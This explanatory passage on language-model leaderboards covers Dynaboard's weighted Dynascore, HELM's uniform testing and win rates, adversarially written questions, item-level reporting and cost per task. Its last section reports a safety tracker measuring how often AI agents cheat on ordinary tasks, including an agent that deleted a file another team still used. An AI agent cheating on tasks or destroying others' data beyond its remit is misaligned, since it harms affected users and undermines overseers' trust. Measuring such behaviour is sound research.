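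Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require developers to report each model's size, speed and energy use. They don't propose one better ranking, because users want different things. Instead, each user could choose how much each measure counts and filter out models that are too big. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also expect this to help developers with few resources, who could compete on efficiency even if they can't afford to train the most accurate model.

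Santy and Bhattacharya adopted these proposals for machine translation. They noted that a model's size and speed are easy to report, but that judging whether a translation reads well may require people. They also suggested showing how evenly a model performs across tasks or languages, for example with entropy. They gave no formula, but one could calculate entropy from each task's share of the model's total score. A model that scores 90%, 60% and 30% on three tasks then has an entropy of 1.46 bits, while one that scores 60% on all three has the maximum, 1.58 bits. A model that scores 25% on every task by guessing also has the maximum, so entropy is useful only alongside the average score.

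Some tables already have the columns that such filters need. For each model, Epoch AI's table lists a Capabilities Index value with upper and lower bounds, the release date and whether the model is open. Readers can use the table to rank open models separately.

### How the Dynascore works

In 2021, the team behind Dynabench built Dynaboard, a leaderboard that lets users choose how much each measure counts toward the ranking. Developers upload the model itself instead of its scores, as Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues explain in *Dynaboard*. The platform then runs every model on the same hardware and measures its performance, speed and memory use. To test fairness, it swaps the names and genders in a text, and to test robustness, it adds typing errors. It then checks how often the model's answers change.

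These measures have different units, so the platform converts them all into points of performance:

Dynascore = sum of (weight × value / exchange rate)

The exchange rate is the amount of a measure that counts as much as one point of performance. The platform estimates it from the models on the leaderboard:

1. Sort the models by performance.
2. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance, and ignore the sign. Skip pairs whose performance is practically equal.
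3. Average the results.

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other four measures get an eighth each. Memory enters the formula as the amount saved out of 16 GB, so a higher value is better.

The table compares two models on detecting hate speech. Performance is the F1 score, a common alternative to accuracy. The last column is approximate because it comes from rounded figures.

| Measure | T5 | BERT | Effect on BERT's lead |
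|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 76.59 | 76.58 | −0.005 |
| Examples per second | 5.48 | 7.26 | +0.10 |
| Memory used | 10.47 GB | 3.22 GB | +0.13 |
| Fairness | 86.71 | 86.45 | −0.01 |
| Robustness | 78.52 | 77.35 | −0.05 |
| Dynascore | 45.80 | 45.97 | +0.17 |

If only performance counts, T5 ranks just ahead of the smaller BERT. With the default weights, BERT ranks higher because it is faster and needs less than a third of the memory.

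That case was easy because the two models performed almost equally well. ALBERT, another small model, scored 3.42 points below RoBERTa on the same task and used 1.42 GB less memory. About 7 GB of memory counted as one point, so the saving made up only 0.2 points of the gap. A user who cared only about performance and memory would have to give memory about 94% of the weight for ALBERT to rank higher.

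The exchange rate is fragile because nearly all of it comes from one pair, ALBERT and T5, which differ by 0.25 points of performance and 8.2 GB of memory. Without T5 on the leaderboard, the rate would be about 1.2 GB per point, and ALBERT would pass RoBERTa with only about 75% of the weight on memory. When models perform similarly, the ratios in step 2 can become very large, which makes the other measures count for less. Ma and colleagues warn that a Dynascore is meaningful only relative to the other models on the same leaderboard.

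At the bottom of the table, the default weights also ranked a baseline that always gave the same answer above the simple model FastText. The task was sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. FastText scored 53.32 and the baseline scored 35.93, but the baseline's Dynascore was 57.94 against FastText's 57.39. The baseline has perfect fairness and robustness because its answers never change. A filter that removed models below a minimum performance would avoid this problem, and it would suit a user who wants, say, the smallest model with at least 80% accuracy.

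Changing the weights given to different metrics can reorder models, but it can't reveal differences hidden by a ceiling or floor. In the invented table at the start, models G and H both scored about as well as random guessing. Adding speed and memory would put one of them ahead, but the reader still wouldn't know which one answers questions better.

### The same tests for every model

Users can compare models only if somebody has tested them in the same way. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) set out to test 30 models from 12 organisations this way. Their project, HELM, had 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language. Before HELM, models had results on an average of 17.9% of these scenarios, or about three of the 16. T5 and an Anthropic model were not tested on any of the same datasets in the papers that introduced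 them, and several models had no public results.

HELM raised the coverage to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. Every model got the same prompts with the same five worked examples, because small changes to a prompt could move a model's accuracy on a scenario from 30% to 80%. The researchers acknowledge that some models might do better with other prompts. The choice of prompt matters especially for small models, which are sometimes able to answer a question but not in the required format.

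Even with full coverage, the headline ranking can depend on which models are in the table. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) says that HELM combined the scenarios using a mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. Suppose model X beats model Y on one scenario and loses to it on another, so that both have a win rate of 50%. Then a third model, Z, is added, and it finishes between them on the first scenario and behind both on the second. X now has 75% and Y still has 50%, so X ranks above Y although neither model has changed.

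A win rate also ignores the size of each win. If two models score 25.5% and 24.5% on a four-option test, the first gets a full win even though the difference is probably luck. For weak models on hard scenarios, the underlying scores are therefore a better guide than the win rate.

HELM no longer fills this role for new models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and the leaderboards will get no new evaluations. Contributors can still add notable models to the software, but they can't add "low-effort finetunes", so small variants of existing models are unlikely to qualify. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026), which appeared less than a week before the change, applied the same approach to six Arabic tasks, including financial and legal questions, and logged every request and response.

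### Questions written to defeat current models

Dynabench collects new questions whenever models improve, to prevent saturation. A person writes a question intended to make a current model fail and immediately sees the model's answer. Other people then check that the question has a correct answer. The organisers train a stronger model, often with the new questions, and start another round against it.

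Kiela and colleagues started one of their tasks from ANLI, which has three such rounds. In each question, a model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. Models that scored above 90% on older tests of this kind couldn't exceed 50% on the second and third rounds, at most about 17 points better than guessing.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide direct evidence about weaker models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They trained 18 models on the older tests and then tested them on ANLI. About half scored at chance on the first round, and most did on the second and third, where only the largest DeBERTa models, the strongest in the group, did clearly better.

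In a larger experiment, the same researchers created hard tests by filtering existing ones. They used one model, the adversary, to convert each question into a list of numbers, and trained many simple classifiers on those numbers. They then removed the test questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few questions qualified for removal.

On MNLI, a test with the same three options as ANLI, the 18 models originally scored between 60.2% and 90.8%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, they all scored between about 35% and 45%, and their order changed greatly. Some of the remaining differences may reflect the answer key more than the models, because the filter tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Filtering did less damage to two tests of everyday reasoning, where most models stayed far above chance and the stronger ones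 still tended to rank higher.

*Beat the AI* (2020) lets readers see how the strength of the adversary affects the gaps between models. People wrote three sets of questions about short passages, each designed to defeat a different model, the weakest of which was BiDAF. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one. All the models had trained only on ordinary questions, and the scores are averages over ten training runs.

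| Questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Written to defeat BiDAF | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| Written to defeat BERT | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| Written to defeat RoBERTa | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 |

RoBERTa led BiDAF by 16 points on ordinary questions and by 43 on questions written to defeat BiDAF. The lead fell to 26 points on questions written to defeat BERT, a stronger model, and to 10 on questions written to defeat RoBERTa itself. The 43-point gap is partly a selection effect, since people kept those questions because a copy of BiDAF had failed them. Selection also hurt RoBERTa, which led BERT on the questions written to defeat BiDAF and BERT but fell behind it on those written to defeat RoBERTa.

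Weaker models can therefore score close to the floor on questions that a strong model gets wrong. Keeping the earlier rounds helps, because weak models can still answer some of those questions. Dynaboard can also run an old model on new questions, since it has the model itself. Kiela and colleagues also mention rewarding people for questions that leave a model very uncertain, even if it answers correctly. If the model in the loop were small, this could produce questions suited to small models.

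### Results by difficulty and by question

A leaderboard can include both easy and hard questions and report results on each separately. The table shows results for two invented models on a test of 200 questions with written answers. Other models' results determine which group each question belongs in.

| Questions | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 49 | 34 |
| Next 50 | 35 | 27 |
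| Next 50 | 12 | 22 |
| Hardest 50 | 4 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Both models score 50%, but P is much more reliable on easy questions and Q solves more of the hard ones. P is the better choice for simple requests. Q may do well in one subject and badly in the others, which a second breakdown by subject could show.

The breakdown requires no new testing, but each group's scores are less precise because they come from only a quarter of the questions. In the second group, P's lead of 16 percentage points has a standard error of almost 10. Results in the hardest group are also harder to interpret because faulty questions tend to collect there. If even the easiest questions are too hard for a weak model, it will score at the floor in every group.

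*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell et al., 2023) calls for detailed breakdowns and the release of results for each item. With item-level results, other researchers can choose their own groups, correct errors in the answer key and rescore old models, or estimate the item difficulties that an adaptive test needs. Liang and colleagues released all of HELM's prompts and responses, and the *Every Eval Ever* repository now collects item-level results from many sources in a shared format.

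The main objection is that published questions can end up in training data. For this reason, the AI security company Gray Swan keeps the questions private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. An operator could still publish each model's result on each numbered question without showing the text. Outsiders could then estimate each question's difficulty, but they couldn't check the answer key.

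### Cost per task and rates of cheating

Readers can learn a lot from results for models outside the lead. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index and Muse Ember 36, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index, so a short list of leaders would probably omit both Meta models.

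Listing costs beside scores lets a user decide whether eight more points are worth 50 times the price. If the index were the percentage of tasks solved, Ember would still be about 41 times cheaper per solved task. But failed tasks add further costs, especially if somebody has to find and fix them. The two totals also don't show whether Ember fails a few more tasks of every kind or nearly all tasks of one kind.

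Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table gives cheating rates for eight of the 20 models, from Gray Swan and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

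| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The six best models cheated in between 0.8% and 4.1% of their runs, but some models in the full table cheated in more than half. A reader who saw only the top six might conclude that cheating is rare and that the choice of model hardly matters. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, which matters to anyone who wants to run an agent on their own computers.

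The long lower part of this table is also easier to interpret than the top. With 125 runs per model, the fewest the design allows, a rate of 0.8% would be one run and 4.1% about five. Luck could therefore explain some of the order among the leaders, but not the difference between 4% and 63%.

A model's rate of cheating, whether high or low, doesn't necessarily show how well it can do the work. A model might avoid cheating because it follows the rules or because it never finds the loophole. To tell which, a reader needs the share of tasks that each model completed honestly. The table also has results for only 20 models, although Gray Swan has published 78 model reports.
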